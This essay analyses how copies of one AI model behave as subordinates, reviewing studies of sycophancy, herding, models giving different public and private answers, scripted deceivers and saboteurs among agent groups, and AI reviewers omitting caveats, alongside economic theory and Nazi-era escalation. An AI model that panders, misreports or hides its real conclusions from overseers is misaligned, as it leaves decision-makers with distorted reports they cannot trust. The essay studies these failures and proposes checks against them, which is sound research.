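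The task also has no right answer. An agent recommending songs to others might reasonably treat popularity as evidence of what they like, so following the count is not clearly a mistake. Hashemi and colleagues use "cascade" for any self-reinforcing drift away from independent judgment, a looser definition than the one in Bikhchandani and colleagues' model. The experiment measures herding rather than pandering, because no superior expressed a wish.

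### Yielding to peers

On factual questions, a model that goes along with other models can end up with the wrong answer. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, 400 humanities questions that it could answer correctly on its own. When three other models argued persuasively for a wrong answer and a closing line stated that all three agreed, Llama switched to that answer on 76% of the questions. It switched on 44% when a user simply insisted on the wrong answer.

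Much of the effect came from the stated consensus. When the same arguments appeared as anonymous perspectives without the closing line, Llama gave in on 36% of the questions. Adding the line raised this to 81%.

When Kumarappan and Mujoo placed the arguments in the part of the conversation reserved for the model's own earlier answers, the model gave in on 98% of the questions. Deliberately bad arguments succeeded 93% of the time there, compared with 30% when they came from named peers. This is the most relevant result for copies, because a company that feeds one copy's output to another as if the second had written it could remove most of the second copy's resistance. However, the peers in the study were other models following a script, and nobody has shown that newer models are this easy to sway.

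This weakness doesn't seem to come from training on approval. In 10 of 12 comparisons across four model families, the version with only pre-training gave in at least as often as the version trained to follow instructions. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that much of a model's sycophancy is in place before preference training.

A single peer who argued for the right answer lowered the rate of giving in by 54 to 73 percentage points. The best defensive prompt lowered it by about as much under the kind of pressure it was designed for, but by only 14 to 28 points under other kinds. So one honest dissenter can protect a group, but a group of copies that share an error may not have one.

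Making copies better at resisting each other's mistakes can also make them less likely to accept valid corrections. Hashemi and colleagues cite a comparison of 23 models in which measures that helped a model resist mistaken peers generally had this effect.

### Conforming in public

The experiments so far record what agents say, but an agent may say one thing to its colleagues and another in private. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model debate decisions such as whether to promote an employee or submit a manuscript. Each debate lasted five rounds. At each turn, an agent gave an off-the-record answer, which the other never saw, and then a public one.

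Without added pressure, the first agent's two answers conflicted about 3% of the time. When the researchers gave it a reason to side with the other agent, such as a debt to a sponsor or a grant that depended on the other's goodwill, the conflict rate rose to an average of 40% across ten models. The rate was about 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and over 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The second agent, which had the same weights but no such pressure, almost never contradicted itself.

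This result strengthens the case that copies respond to incentives. In the promotion scenario, one agent said off the record that it had publicly supported the candidate out of respect for its sponsor's influence, although it found the evidence insufficient. A copy has no career, but when a role prompt describes one, some models act as if they had a reputation to protect. If a company prompts its agents to play ambitious junior analysts, the agents may flatter as such analysts would.

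Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues stress that the private answers do not reveal the model's beliefs. A model playing a junior researcher may produce a candid aside because a story about a junior researcher would contain one.

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) examined a model's internal computations instead of relying on what it said. They used questions with an unstated middle step, such as Spain when the question asks for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. After the model answered Madrid, scripted peers all said Rome. To test whether a model that switched to Rome still represented Spain internally, Ni and Zou used a technique that translates the model's intermediate computations into the words it is inclined to produce.

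In three of four open models, agents that had switched still represented the original middle step. That step appeared among the top 100 candidate words more often than an unrelated name did, by 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B and by 22 and 24 points in two others. In Llama-3.1-8B the difference was only 3 points. When Ni and Zou hid the agent's own first answer from it, the difference was 25 to 43 points in all four models, so the agents weren't just rereading what they had written.

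"Dissent" is a strong word for this, because the agents also represented the country corresponding to their peers' answer, and a model can have a trace of Spain without still believing the answer is Madrid. When Ni and Zou artificially strengthened the trace, only the two Qwen models returned to their original answers.

Their most practical finding may be a side result. Qwen3.5-4B conformed to its peers on 8% of questions when its own first answer was visible to it, and on 89% when it wasn't. Having each copy write down an answer before reading the others', and keeping that answer in view, is a simple precaution that may help a great deal with some models.

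### Agreeing only in private

Groups of copies can also show the reverse pattern. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had groups of ten agents running on the same model discuss a factual question for 16 rounds. In some groups, one or three agents were told to keep asserting a particular false answer. After each round, the researchers privately asked each of the other agents for its answer.

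Without these saboteurs, only 0.6% of agents ended up with the false answer, compared with 44.8% with one saboteur and 60.5% with three. The false answer was much less visible in the discussion. In groups with three saboteurs, the other agents gave it privately in 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. In public, they mostly hedged or talked about something else.

The extra copies gave little protection against a saboteur. An agent alone with one saboteur ended up with the false answer 45.6% of the time, compared with 39.3% for agents in a group of ten on the same questions, a difference that was not statistically significant. Agents that still knew the right answer publicly rejected the false one in only 62% of their turns.

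Part of the gap between private and public answers may come from the wording of the private question. It called for an answer based on the agent's knowledge and the discussion, so some agents may have been reporting what they had heard. But the false answers persisted when Huang and colleagues asked agents for their own views.

The two patterns probably differ because the agents were under different pressures. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues penalized open disagreement, which gave agents a reason to agree only in public. Huang and colleagues didn't penalize disagreement but repeated a false claim for many rounds, which gave agents something that looked like evidence. In both cases, copies of the same model made public statements that didn't match their private answers. Copies that agree in a meeting may therefore have objections that the director could still recover, and most copies may have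 already accepted an error even when a meeting is inconclusive.

### Finding out why copies agree

To investigate ten approvals from copies, a director can ask the same copies again in private and give the same files to fresh copies that have had no contact with anyone. The results she should expect depend on why the original copies agreed.

| Why all ten approved | The same copies, asked in private | Fresh copies with the same files |
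| --- | --- | --- |
| They learned from each other | approve | differ |
| They went along in public | some object | differ |
| They share a cause | approve | approve |

The fresh copies are the more useful check, because they can reveal herding even when the original ten have come to believe what they said.

Asking in private also doesn't prevent pandering, because it hides a copy's answer from its colleagues but not from the director, and a pandering copy tailors its answer to what she hopes to hear. If the fresh copies approve too, she should test them for pandering by changing her stated hope. If they still approve, either the plan is good or the copies share some other error, and she will need evidence from outside the model to tell which.

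## What comparing subordinates reveals

Managers who can't check a report themselves often compare subordinates with each other. Copies of one model meet economists' conditions for useful comparisons unusually well. But comparing copies only reveals how they differ, so it can expose a careless copy and miss a habit of pandering that they all share.

### Yardstick comparison

Yardstick comparison means judging a subordinate against others who face the same conditions. Shleifer (1985) proposed it in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* for regulated monopolies, which have little reason to cut costs that the regulator lets them pass on to customers. In his scheme, the price a firm receives depends on the costs of identical firms. If the others spend $10 per unit, a firm that cuts its own cost to $8 keeps the difference. Medicare, the American public health insurer, pays hospitals in a similar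 way.

The same method works for employees. Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, give the example of salesmen whose results depend partly on regional conditions that the head office can't observe. The output of salesman i is

yᵢ = zᵢ + η

Here zᵢ depends on salesman i's own effort and luck, and η is a shock that affects everyone in the region. The difference between two salesmen's outputs is z₁ − z₂, so the shock cancels out. If a slump cuts each one's sales by 20, to 70 and 60, the head office can still see that one sold 10 more than the other. With enough salesmen, ranking them works as well as observing the shock. Nalebuff and Stiglitz point out in *Prizes and incentives* that relative pay adjusts automatically to changes that affect everyone.

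When no shock affects all the salesmen, comparing them only makes each one's pay depend on his colleagues' luck, and Green and Stokey show that individual contracts are then better. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, concludes that "competition per se is worthless" and that comparing agents is useful only for extracting information.

These models therefore rely on errors that subordinates share, and assume independence only in zᵢ, the part that remains after subtraction. Copies fit these assumptions well because they share a bias and, in Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, their remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated.

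### What drops out between copies

By the report equation, the reports of two subordinates with the same evidence and the same perceived wish differ by

r₁ − r₂ = (β₁ − β₂)(w − θ) + ε₁ − ε₂

In the sales example, the nervous new hire with a pull of 0.5 and the retiring colleague with a pull of 0 differ by 7.5 points on average. The director can't tell from the gap which of them is closer to the evidence, but she has a reason to ask. Two copies have the same β, so the first term is zero and their reports differ only by noise. Their shared pandering cancels out of the comparison, as the regional slump did.

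Comparing the copies with each other can show the director which one misread a spreadsheet. It doesn't help her forecast sales, because the comparison removes whatever the copies have in common, including the error she most needs to find. The same problem arises after the results are in. If all the copies forecast 3 points too high, scoring them against each other will make the average copy look perfect, while scoring them against actual sales will expose the error.

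The firms in Shleifer's model could also share the fault of padding their costs. But each firm could profit by cutting its padding while the others kept theirs. Copies that pander out of habit have no similar incentive to change, so ranking them doesn't stop the pandering.

Comparing copies exposes pandering if the copies think their bosses want different answers. If the head of sales hopes for 100 and the head of finance hopes for 70, the copies working for them will give answers that differ by 30β on average, even if they use the same files. That is 6 points if the pull β is 0.2.

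### Promotion contests

Comparing subordinates can also cause pandering. In Nyman and Cummins's model, employees gather private information, make an investment decision and compete for a promotion. They become yes-men when their supervisor has a strong prior opinion and little information arrives later to correct it. The firm can reduce the problem by using individual contracts, having a committee judge the employees, or holding contests between people with similar tasks, whose information is more correlated.

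That last remedy may help less with copies than it seems to. Nyman and Cummins find that the yes-man problem eases when the employees' sources of uncertainty are more strongly correlated, plausibly because luck then affects the contest less. But that correlation concerns what the employees don't know about the investment, and copies also share a tendency to agree with the supervisor. The committee remedy is weaker with copies too, because it relies on diluting the influence of any one supervisor's opinion, and a committee of copies is likely to start with much the same opinion.

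Copies at work probably don't compete with each other. They have no promotion to win, although some models behave as if they did when a prompt gives them a career. A company can still produce some of the effects of a contest by selecting among their outputs. Suppose five copies make forecasts that average 88, with a standard deviation of 5, and the director adopts the highest because it is closest to her hope of 100. On average, she will adopt a forecast of about 94, even though no copy tried to beat the others.

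### Training as a contest

The competition that shapes a model's behavior happens mostly in training, when a rater chooses between two answers, often from the same model. An employee passed over for promotion keeps his own character, but the rater's choice changes the weights that every copy will have, so the habits behind winning answers spread to all of them.

In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hörner and Onuchic (2026) model such a contest between two chatbots. One knows the answer to a question and the other knows nothing about it. A judge with her own rough estimate of the answer tries to pick the informed chatbot, and each chatbot aims only to be picked.

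For example, suppose the right answer is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150, and the judge's estimate is off by at most 12.5. She can rule out any answer more than 12.5 away from her estimate. An answer between 75 and 125 from the uninformed chatbot survives this check 25% of the time, while an answer of 50 or 150 survives only 12.5% of the time. If the judge tosses a coin whenever both chatbots' answers survive, the uninformed chatbot does best with a moderate answer, so it panders by giving one she is likely to find plausible.

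The judge can remove this incentive by favoring the more extreme of two plausible answers. To balance the odds exactly, an uninformed answer that survives must win about 92% of the time if it is 150 and about 46% of the time if it is 100. Every uninformed answer then has the same overall chance of winning, about 11.5%, and the informed chatbot does best by telling the truth. Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other mechanism would help the judge pick the informed chatbot more often.

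This result is encouraging for training by comparison, but real raters may not meet its conditions. They would have to favor the less expected answer when both are plausible, but preference data suggests that they tend to favor answers that match their beliefs. Some pandering also returns in the model if right answers cluster near the middle of the range, or if the judge trusts one chatbot more from the start. The model also assumes that exactly one chatbot is informed. Copies that have read the same files are either both informed or both uninformed, so the judge may have no informed answer to pick.

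### Rewards for matching reports

A superior who can't check the facts could reward subordinates whose reports match. The theory behind this comes from auctions in which bidders have information about each other that the seller lacks. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Cremer and McLean, 1988) shows when the seller can use that information to earn as much as if she knew what each bidder was willing to pay.

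The method amounts to a side bet on whether two subordinates' reports match. Suppose two analysts each have a file that is equally likely to be favorable or unfavorable, and the files agree 80% of the time. The director pays each analyst $1 if their reports match and charges each $4 if they don't. If his colleague is honest, an analyst on average breaks even by reporting honestly, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, and loses $3 by reporting the opposite of his file.

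According to *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019), even an arbitrarily small correlation is typically enough in theory. But weak correlation requires large stakes. If the files agree only 51% of the time, a bet that pays $49 for a match and charges $51 for a mismatch breaks even on average with honest reporting, and lying costs only $2 on average. Amarante's *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions* (2003) cites a proof by Robert that the seller can't extract everything if bidders dislike risk or have limited liability for losses.

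The side bet also has a loophole. If both analysts always report "favorable", they always match and earn $1 each time, which is more than they would earn by reporting honestly. Human analysts would have to coordinate to exploit this. Copies that lean toward the answer the director wants will match without communicating or even knowing about the reward.

Peer prediction, a family of schemes that pay people according to how their reports relate to those of their peers, tries to close this loophole. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. A small model predicts one participant's answer twice, before and after seeing another participant's answer. The second participant's score is the improvement:

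log P(answer 1 | answer 2) − log P(answer 1)

If everyone always gives the same answer, the small model can already predict it easily, so nobody scores. But a director's hopes vary from question to question. If the small model doesn't know them, seeing one pandering report can help it predict another very well, so pandering scores well.

In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, and it recovered most of its lost accuracy. The predictor had only 135 million weights, about a sixtieth as many as Llama.

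Their guarantee covers a participant who deceives alone. In a further test, they told one, two or three of four copies of Llama to deceive. When a 7-billion-weight model made the predictions, the deceivers outscored the honest copies once they made up half the group. With a much smaller predictor, the honest copies still scored higher in most cases, but the results were mixed when three of the four deceived. Pandering that comes with the weights would affect all four copies. Peer prediction also rewards participants for reporting what they privately conclude, so it can't correct a copy whose habit led it to conclude 88.

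Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, found a more general weakness. Students who grade each other's essays can produce matching grades by judging only length or grammar, which takes less work than judging quality. Gao and colleagues prove that when such low-effort signals exist, no scheme based only on the reports can guarantee that careful honesty leaves graders best off. A director's stated hope is such a signal, because every copy can read it without opening the files.

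They recommend checking a random sample of reports against a trusted evaluation and paying a flat rate for the rest. Suppose careful grading costs a student $1 worth of effort and raises the chance of agreeing with a teaching assistant from 50% to 80%. If agreement pays $10, checking a third of the essays is enough to cover the effort. This method needs fewer trusted evaluations than one that adds peer prediction, provided the peer-prediction scheme meets a condition that all the applicable schemes they knew of met.

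Copies may also match because they misread a document in the same way. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* estimates a correlation of 0.72 between the errors agents make when they extract information from the same noisy source. Rewarding the number of reports makes the problem worse. In a market simulation in *The Market Is the Reward* (2026), paying a monitoring agent per report filled the record with repeats and raised wrongly settled contracts from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulated world.

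### When the superior is also a copy

A superior that reads the files itself can compare a report with its own estimate. If it is a copy of the subordinate, their shared bias cancels out in the comparison, as in the earlier argument about Prendergast's boss. Models with different product names can still share a bias. Kim and colleagues found that a Llama model that handles images and the earlier text-only Llama model it was apparently built on gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong.

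A superior that doesn't read the files depends on what its subordinates send. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in this position. In one task, an AI area chair read a conference paper, the authors' rebuttal and four reviews, then sent a recommendation to an AI program chair, which made the decision. Three vague reviews argued against the real conference's decision, and one specific review argued for it. The program chair sided with the vague majority for 20% of papers when the model was Claude Opus 5, and for 71% when it was GLM-5.3.

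Some of those decisions reflected the models' own judgments of the papers. The models disagreed with the real conference 31% of the time on average when given only the paper, and 48% of the time when also given the misleading majority. The reviews caused no net change in Opus 5's disagreement rate but raised GLM-5.3's by 47 percentage points.

The second chair agreed with the first chair's recommendation in 933 of 944 cases, although it had the same paper and reviews. Even when instructed to override recommendations based only on counting votes, it agreed in 891 of 939 cases. In those cases, however, the first chair had received similar instructions and followed the vague majority less often, so the second chair had less to correct.

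In another task, AI committee chairs reported evidence from witnesses who had attached two limitations to each main claim. On average, the chairs left out both limitations for 47% of the claims they cited. Human annotators disagreed widely about what counted as leaving one out, so the figure is only useful for comparing models. Still, if a copy reports "88, though the order book supports 85", the second half may not reach the director. The models did better with a record to check against. AI judges repeated a planted false fact in only 2.9% of rulings, although the cases were real and the judges may have recognized them.

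The experiment provides little evidence about copies in particular. Xie and colleagues prepared the subordinates' texts in advance and didn't compare seniors that shared a model with their subordinates to seniors that didn't.

Pandering can also build up as reports pass through a hierarchy. Suppose a senior copy treats a subordinate's report of 88 as its evidence, and its own superior also hopes for 100. With a pull of 0.2, it closes a fifth of the remaining 12 points and reports 90.4. A third layer would report 92.3. After k layers, the combined pull is

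1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

which is 0.49 for three layers. Human managers with an average pull of 0.2 would add as much on average, but a manager who doesn't pander would pass on 88 unchanged, and a contrarian would lower it.

### Measuring the pull and correcting for it

A shared bias does have one large advantage over the varied biases of a human staff. A company can measure it once, on a few copies, and correct the reports of all the others.

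The earlier test for pandering, which changes only the director's stated hope, also measures the pull. Suppose one group of fresh copies reads that she hopes for 100 and reports 88 on average, while a second group with the same files reads that she hopes for 60 and reports 80. The hopes differ by 40 and the reports by 8, so

β = (88 − 80)/(100 − 60) = 0.2

Rearranging the report equation then gives the forecast that the evidence supports:

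θ = (r − βw)/(1 − β) = (88 − 0.2 × 100)/0.8 = 85

The second group gives the same answer, since (80 − 12)/0.8 is also 85.

The test doesn't need many copies. With 25 copies in each group and noise of 5, the standard error of β is about 0.035. If the company uses the estimate of β to correct the average of 25 new reports in the same situation, the typical error falls from 3.2 points to 1.4. In a human department, the company would have to estimate a separate β for each person, including every new hire, whereas one estimate for copies could last until the company changes the model or the instructions.

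A developer can also correct for sycophancy during training. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop preference training from making the model more sycophantic. The developer would need a reliable way to detect agreement during training. The penalty would also leave in place any sycophancy the model had before preference training, and Yang and colleagues found that this was most of the sycophancy in the models they tested.

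### Where the correction can fail

The calculation assumes that the report equation is linear. If the copies shifted their reports strongly toward a hope of 100 but only slightly toward a hope of 60, the groups might report 88 and 84. The estimated β would then be 0.1, and the corrected forecast would be 86.7, which is still too high.

Adding a control group that isn't told what result is hoped for would reveal this. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar design to study anchoring, the pull of a number on the estimate that follows it. It pairs each prompt containing a high or low number with a control prompt that has a string of X's in place of the number. In the sales example, if the control group reports 85, a linear effect would make reports 3 higher than that for a hope of 100 and 5 lower for a hope of 60.

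The copies might also treat the hope as evidence, in which case correcting for it would discard information. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes a way to check. It presents the same number either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as coming from a reliable source, and measures the pull of each with an index much like β:

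(ln high estimate − ln low estimate) / (ln high anchor − ln low anchor)

When the hopes are 100 and 60 and the reports are 88 and 80, the index is 0.19, close to the β of 0.2. A company could compare how far reports shift toward the hope of a director who has seen the order book with how far they shift toward the hope of one who hasn't. Any shift in the second case is hard to justify as learning.

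The biggest difficulty is that β probably varies from task to task, as the gap between models' pandering scores in conversation and under instructions suggests. Correcting with the wrong β can do harm. If the company assumes a β of 0.2 but the copies don't pander on this task, the correction will turn an honest forecast of 85 into 81.25. If the true β is 0.5, the correction will turn a forecast of 92.5 into 90.6, leaving most of the error.

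One response is to repeat the test for each kind of task, much as *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) repeats a classic anchoring question about African countries in the United Nations with other groups of countries. When the decision matters enough, it is better to run the test on the decision itself. The company then estimates β from the files in question and needs no assumption about other tasks. This requires twice as many copies, which is usually affordable.

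The correction also assumes that copies behave the same way in a test as at work. Even a fresh copy may recognize an invented case as a test and pander less than usual. Xie and colleagues cite experiments in which a label's intended use biased the label a model gave, so even describing the task as calibration could affect the result. The company should use real files and its ordinary instructions. It should not tell working copies that it will adjust their reports unless it told the tested copies the same.

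### Hiding the wish

The director could avoid needing a correction by leaving her hope out of the prompt. If her hope is based on a fact, such as a large new customer, she can give the copies that fact instead.

However, a copy may guess what she hopes for. It might find last year's target in the files, or assume that sales directors like high figures. If every copy guesses 100, they will report 88 on average, just as if she had told them. People would guess too, but their guesses would probably vary more. If copies that weren't told her hope report the same average as copies told that she hopes for 100, hiding her hope has probably made no difference.

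She could tell half of the copies that she hopes for a high figure and the other half that she hopes for a low one, instead of hiding her hope. The average report is then (1 − β)θ plus β times the average hope. With hopes of 100 and 60, the average hope is 80 and the average report is 84, 1 point below what the evidence supports. She doesn't need to estimate β, but the method works well only if the right answer is roughly midway between the two hopes, and she doesn't know that answer in advance.

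### Checking against outcomes

Changing the hope can't reveal an error that stays the same whatever the director wants. Suppose training has also made the copies generally optimistic, so they add 4 points to every forecast. The two groups then report 92 and 84. The estimate of β is still 0.2, but the corrected forecast is (92 − 20)/0.8 = 90, which is 5 points too high, so the correction has increased the constant error from 4 points to 5.

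Comparing forecasts with actual sales can expose a constant bias. If the evidence typically misses sales by 5 points and a corrected average adds an error of 1.4 points, a single quarter's miss has a standard deviation of about 5.2 points, which is too large to reveal a bias of 5 points. Over 16 forecasts, the standard error of the average miss falls to 1.3 points, and the bias becomes clear.

One department would need four years to collect 16 quarterly forecasts. But if 16 departments use copies of the same model for similar forecasts, the company could have enough data after one quarter, because each department's results are also evidence about the others' copies. A human analyst's record is mostly evidence about that analyst. This works only if the departments' luck is reasonably independent, since a recession that hit all of them in the same quarter would look like a shared bias in the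 forecasts. Such a common shock is a problem here, although it made comparison useful to Green and Stokey's head office.

Outcomes are also missing for plans that didn't go ahead. If the director hopes to reject a proposal and her copies lean toward rejection, nobody will find out what the proposal would have earned. For decisions like these, she could ask people she trusts, who don't know what she hoped for, to review a random sample of cases.

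## Escalation with rivals and with copies

An organization can escalate well past what its superior asked for, through a series of steps that nobody ordered as a whole. Historians have studied this process most closely in Nazi Germany, where officials competed to carry out what they took to be Hitler's aims. Copies of one model might not escalate in the same way.

### Working towards the Führer

In *Cumulative radicalisation and progressive self-destruction as structural determinants of the Nazi dictatorship*, the historian Hans Mommsen (2012) describes how the Nazi state broke up as it became more extreme. The party kept creating new agencies, each with its own agenda. These agencies made the regime more efficient in the short term but eventually destroyed the government's unity and authority.

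Ian Kershaw's *Working Towards the Führer* (1993) explains how policy could become more radical without a stream of orders from the top. Hitler disliked reading documents, chaired no formal committees after his first years in power, and usually conveyed his wishes orally and in vague terms. In February 1934, Werner Willikens, a senior official in the Ministry of Food, said in a routine speech that Hitler could hardly order everything he intended to achieve, so everyone had a duty to "work towards the Führer along the lines he would wish". He added that those who guessed those wishes well could expect the law to confirm their work one day.

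Kershaw's starkest example comes from the parts of Poland that Germany annexed. Hitler asked the regional party leaders there only to report after ten years that their territories were completely German. Albert Forster in West Prussia and Arthur Greiser in the Warthegau then competed to report it first, although Hitler allegedly didn't want a race.

By May 1942, Greiser had recommended killing 100,000 Jews in his region, and he now proposed killing 35,000 Poles who had incurable tuberculosis. Other officials objected to the new proposal, saying the killings would be hard to keep secret, cause unrest among the Poles, and help foreign propaganda. They thought Hitler should decide. Greiser replied that there was no need to ask, because Hitler had recently told him to use his own judgment about the Jews.

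The people who worked towards Hitler's goals did not all share them. Kershaw lists doctors who believed in eugenics, business owners who wanted a competitor out of the way, officers who wanted a modern army, and citizens who denounced their neighbors to settle scores. Because motives varied so much, almost any radical measure had someone with a reason to push it.

### Competing agencies

The economist Ronald Wintrobe described this more formally. He argued that subordinates in a large organization compete to launch initiatives that serve their superiors, rather than simply obeying orders, and that the most useful subordinates receive the largest rewards.

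Volckart (2003), in *Bureau Competition and Economic Policies in Nazi Germany, 1933-39*, derived a prediction from Wintrobe's idea and checked it against government files. If agencies offered Hitler competing programs, and he rewarded the winners with new powers and sources of income, their programs should have grown closer to his wishes over time. Volckart examined four bodies that made economic policy before the war: two ministries, the German Labor Front (which had replaced the trade unions) and the Reich Sustenance Corporation (which organized farmers and food traders).

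The agencies competed. During a dispute over control of grocers, an official of the Sustenance Corporation threatened representatives of a rival association with several weeks in a concentration camp. But the agencies mostly didn't adapt their programs to what Hitler wanted. When he turned to Hermann Göring's plan for economic self-sufficiency in 1936, the minister of economic affairs, Hjalmar Schacht, didn't respond with a more radical plan. The agriculture minister, Walther Darré, reacted to his loss of influence by retreating further into his own ideology.

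Volckart attributes this to how Hitler treated winners and losers. Hitler rarely dismissed an agency head who had fallen from favor, and he let the losers keep most of their income, so they had little reason to make a better offer. He also tended to back whoever had seized powers most ruthlessly. Agencies therefore put their effort into taking powers from each other instead of finding out what he wanted.

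This is good evidence that rivalry alone doesn't make subordinates follow a superior's wishes ever more closely. It is weaker evidence about racial policy, the subject of Kershaw's worst examples. Under Wintrobe's theory, a dictator like Hitler had no fixed preferences about economic policy and wanted whatever increased his power, which gave his officials little to outbid each other on. But his antisemitism was well known, and agencies made use of it. When the Labor Front set up an exchange for estate agents in Frankfurt, it justified this encroachment on the ministry's territory by promising to exclude Jews. The ministry was unwilling to oppose that argument and settled for a seat on the exchange's board.

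Outbidding therefore seems to require a wish with a clear direction and rewards for following it. A company gives its copies both if it states a direction, such as higher profit, and keeps choosing the proposal that goes furthest in that direction.

### Who volunteers

Rivalry affects some people more than others. Scharpf and Gläßel's *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* examines who joined Intelligence Battalion 601, which was at the center of kidnappings, torture and killings under Argentina's last dictatorship. Under its "up or out" system, the army forced officers to retire if it repeatedly passed them over for promotion. Scharpf and Gläßel argue that officers with failing careers took on work that others avoided because it gave them a chance to prove their value.

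They compared all 4,287 officers who graduated from the military academy between 1947 and 1975, of whom 152 served in the battalion. An otherwise average infantry officer had an estimated 2.5% chance of serving there after graduating at the top of the class, and a 9% chance after graduating at the bottom. Officers who ranked low in their class were also less likely to receive advanced training and more likely to retire early, as the argument about career pressure predicts.

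Even at the bottom of the class, about 91% of such officers never joined. Class rank could reflect officers' traits as well as career pressure, although the result held after adjustments for age, army branch and several features of their schooling and training. The records show who joined, but not whether poor performers then behaved more brutally than their colleagues.

In a book, the two researchers extend the argument to Nazi Germany, where their evidence is weaker because it consists of individual biographies instead of complete personnel records. DW's *Hitler's henchmen killed for promotions and recognition* (2026) recounts one of their cases, Waldemar Klingelhöfer, an opera singer who became a commander in a mobile killing unit. Klingelhöfer had also joined an antisemitic association in 1920, so ambition alone can't explain what he did. Scharpf thinks the same career logic applies in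 companies, according to the University of Copenhagen (2026).

In a department of identical copies, no copy ranks last, and none has a failing career to rescue unless the company's prompts give it one. The pressure to escalate may fall on the developer instead. A developer losing customers to a more compliant competitor has a reason to make its own model more eager to please, and that would change every copy at once.

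### Ten rivals and ten copies

The historical cases suggest that three kinds of people in a varied staff affect escalation: zealots who set the pace, laggards who have the most to gain from a bold move, and objectors who slow it down. Replacing the staff with copies removes all three, and a simple example shows how much the result depends on who is missing.

Suppose an organization revises a policy in five rounds. In each round, ten people propose how far to go beyond the current policy. Their eagerness follows a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 1 unit, so about one person in six would rather pull back. The superior always adopts the boldest proposal.

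The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The policy therefore moves about 2.54 units per round, or 12.7 units in five rounds, although the average person wanted to move it only 5. If ten identical copies of a model with average eagerness replace the staff, they all propose a step of 1, and the policy moves 5 units in five rounds. If the model's eagerness is two standard deviations above average, each step is 3 and the policy moves 15 units.

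The superior's rule for choosing matters for people but not for identical copies:

| Proposal adopted in each round | Ten different people | Ten copies, average eagerness | Ten copies, two deviations above average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The boldest | 12.7 | 5 | 15 |
| The median | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| The most cautious | −2.7 | 5 | 15 |

A superior with a varied staff gets the zealots' policy if she rewards boldness, and the objectors' policy if she gives every member a veto. If her staff are identical copies of one model, she gets that model's policy under any rule, even if every copy has a veto, because they all want the same step.

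Copying also makes organizations differ more from each other. Suppose that each company's model is drawn at random from the same distribution of eagerness as the people, and that people keep the same eagerness in every round. When the superior adopts the boldest proposal, the total has a mean of 12.7 and a standard deviation of 2.9 for human organizations, and a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5 for organizations of copies. An organization of copies goes further than a human one only if its model is more eager than all ten people, which happens one time in eleven, and the superior then has no milder colleague to turn to.

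This assumes that models are, on average, no more eager than people. If training on approval raised the average model's eagerness from 1 to 2.54, copies would on average escalate as far as the human staff under the boldest-proposal rule, and further than the human staff under the other two rules.

The example also assumes that copies make identical proposals, but random sampling and different contexts would make their proposals vary. Suppose the proposals from an average model's copies have a standard deviation of 0.5. The boldest of ten copies then proposes a move of about 1.77 units on average, and five rounds move the policy 8.8 units. With 100 copies, the total is 11.3, and with a little under 600 it matches the total for ten people. Extra copies cost little, so a superior who keeps picking the boldest proposal can recreate much of the outbidding without any rivals. Making copies more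 varied might help when she averages their forecasts, but it worsens escalation when she picks the most extreme proposal.

The human figure may still be too low, because the people in the example never react to losing, whereas Forster and Greiser each knew what the other was doing. If the losers in one round made bolder proposals in the next, the policy would move faster. Copies with no stake in winning might not react this way, though a copy that sees the winning proposal may imitate it.

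### A fixed wish and a moving one

The report equation describes pandering to a fixed wish, which can't overshoot that wish. In the earlier hierarchy, where each layer had a pull of 0.2 and the third reported 92.3, a fourth layer would report 93.9 and a fifth 95.1. By the fifth layer, the figure has moved about two thirds of the way from 85 to the director's hope of 100, and adding more layers would never take it past 100.

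Subordinates have to extrapolate to go further. Suppose the figure is now a sales target that the department revises every quarter. The director approves each target, and her subordinates infer that she would welcome one 15 higher. With the same pull of 0.2, the target rises by 3 each quarter, reaching 100 after five quarters and 115 after ten. With a fixed wish of 100, it would be only 98.4 after ten quarters.

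The two processes look much alike early on. The first revision takes the target to 88 in both, and after five revisions it is 95 if the wish is fixed and 100 if the wish moves. The size of the steps is a better way to tell them apart, because steps toward a fixed wish shrink (3, 2.4, 1.9 and so on), while steps toward a moving wish stay the same. A director worried about escalation should therefore check whether successive changes are getting smaller, as well as how far the target has moved.

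Kershaw draws a similar contrast between Hitler and Stalin. Stalin's methods were barbarous, but forced industrialization was a limited goal, and by the mid-1930s his regime had retreated from some of its radicalism. Hitler's goal of racial purification and empire had no point at which officials could say they had finished. Stalin also sent constant directives, whereas Hitler left his subordinates to work out the next step.

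An instruction to an AI agent can be open-ended in the same way. "Increase sales as much as possible" has no stopping point, unlike "Reach sales of 100". After the director approves a target of 100, human subordinates would probably disagree about what she wants, and some would think she was satisfied. Copies with the same files are more likely to draw the same conclusion. If they all take her approval as a request for more, nobody in the department will question that interpretation, and the correction for a shared pull will not work properly because it requires knowing what the copies think she wants.

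Copies have one advantage here. With very little effort, the director can give every copy the same instructions, which set a limit and state that approval of one target is not a request for a higher one. Hitler's officials had no such limit, and they could gain from the vagueness.

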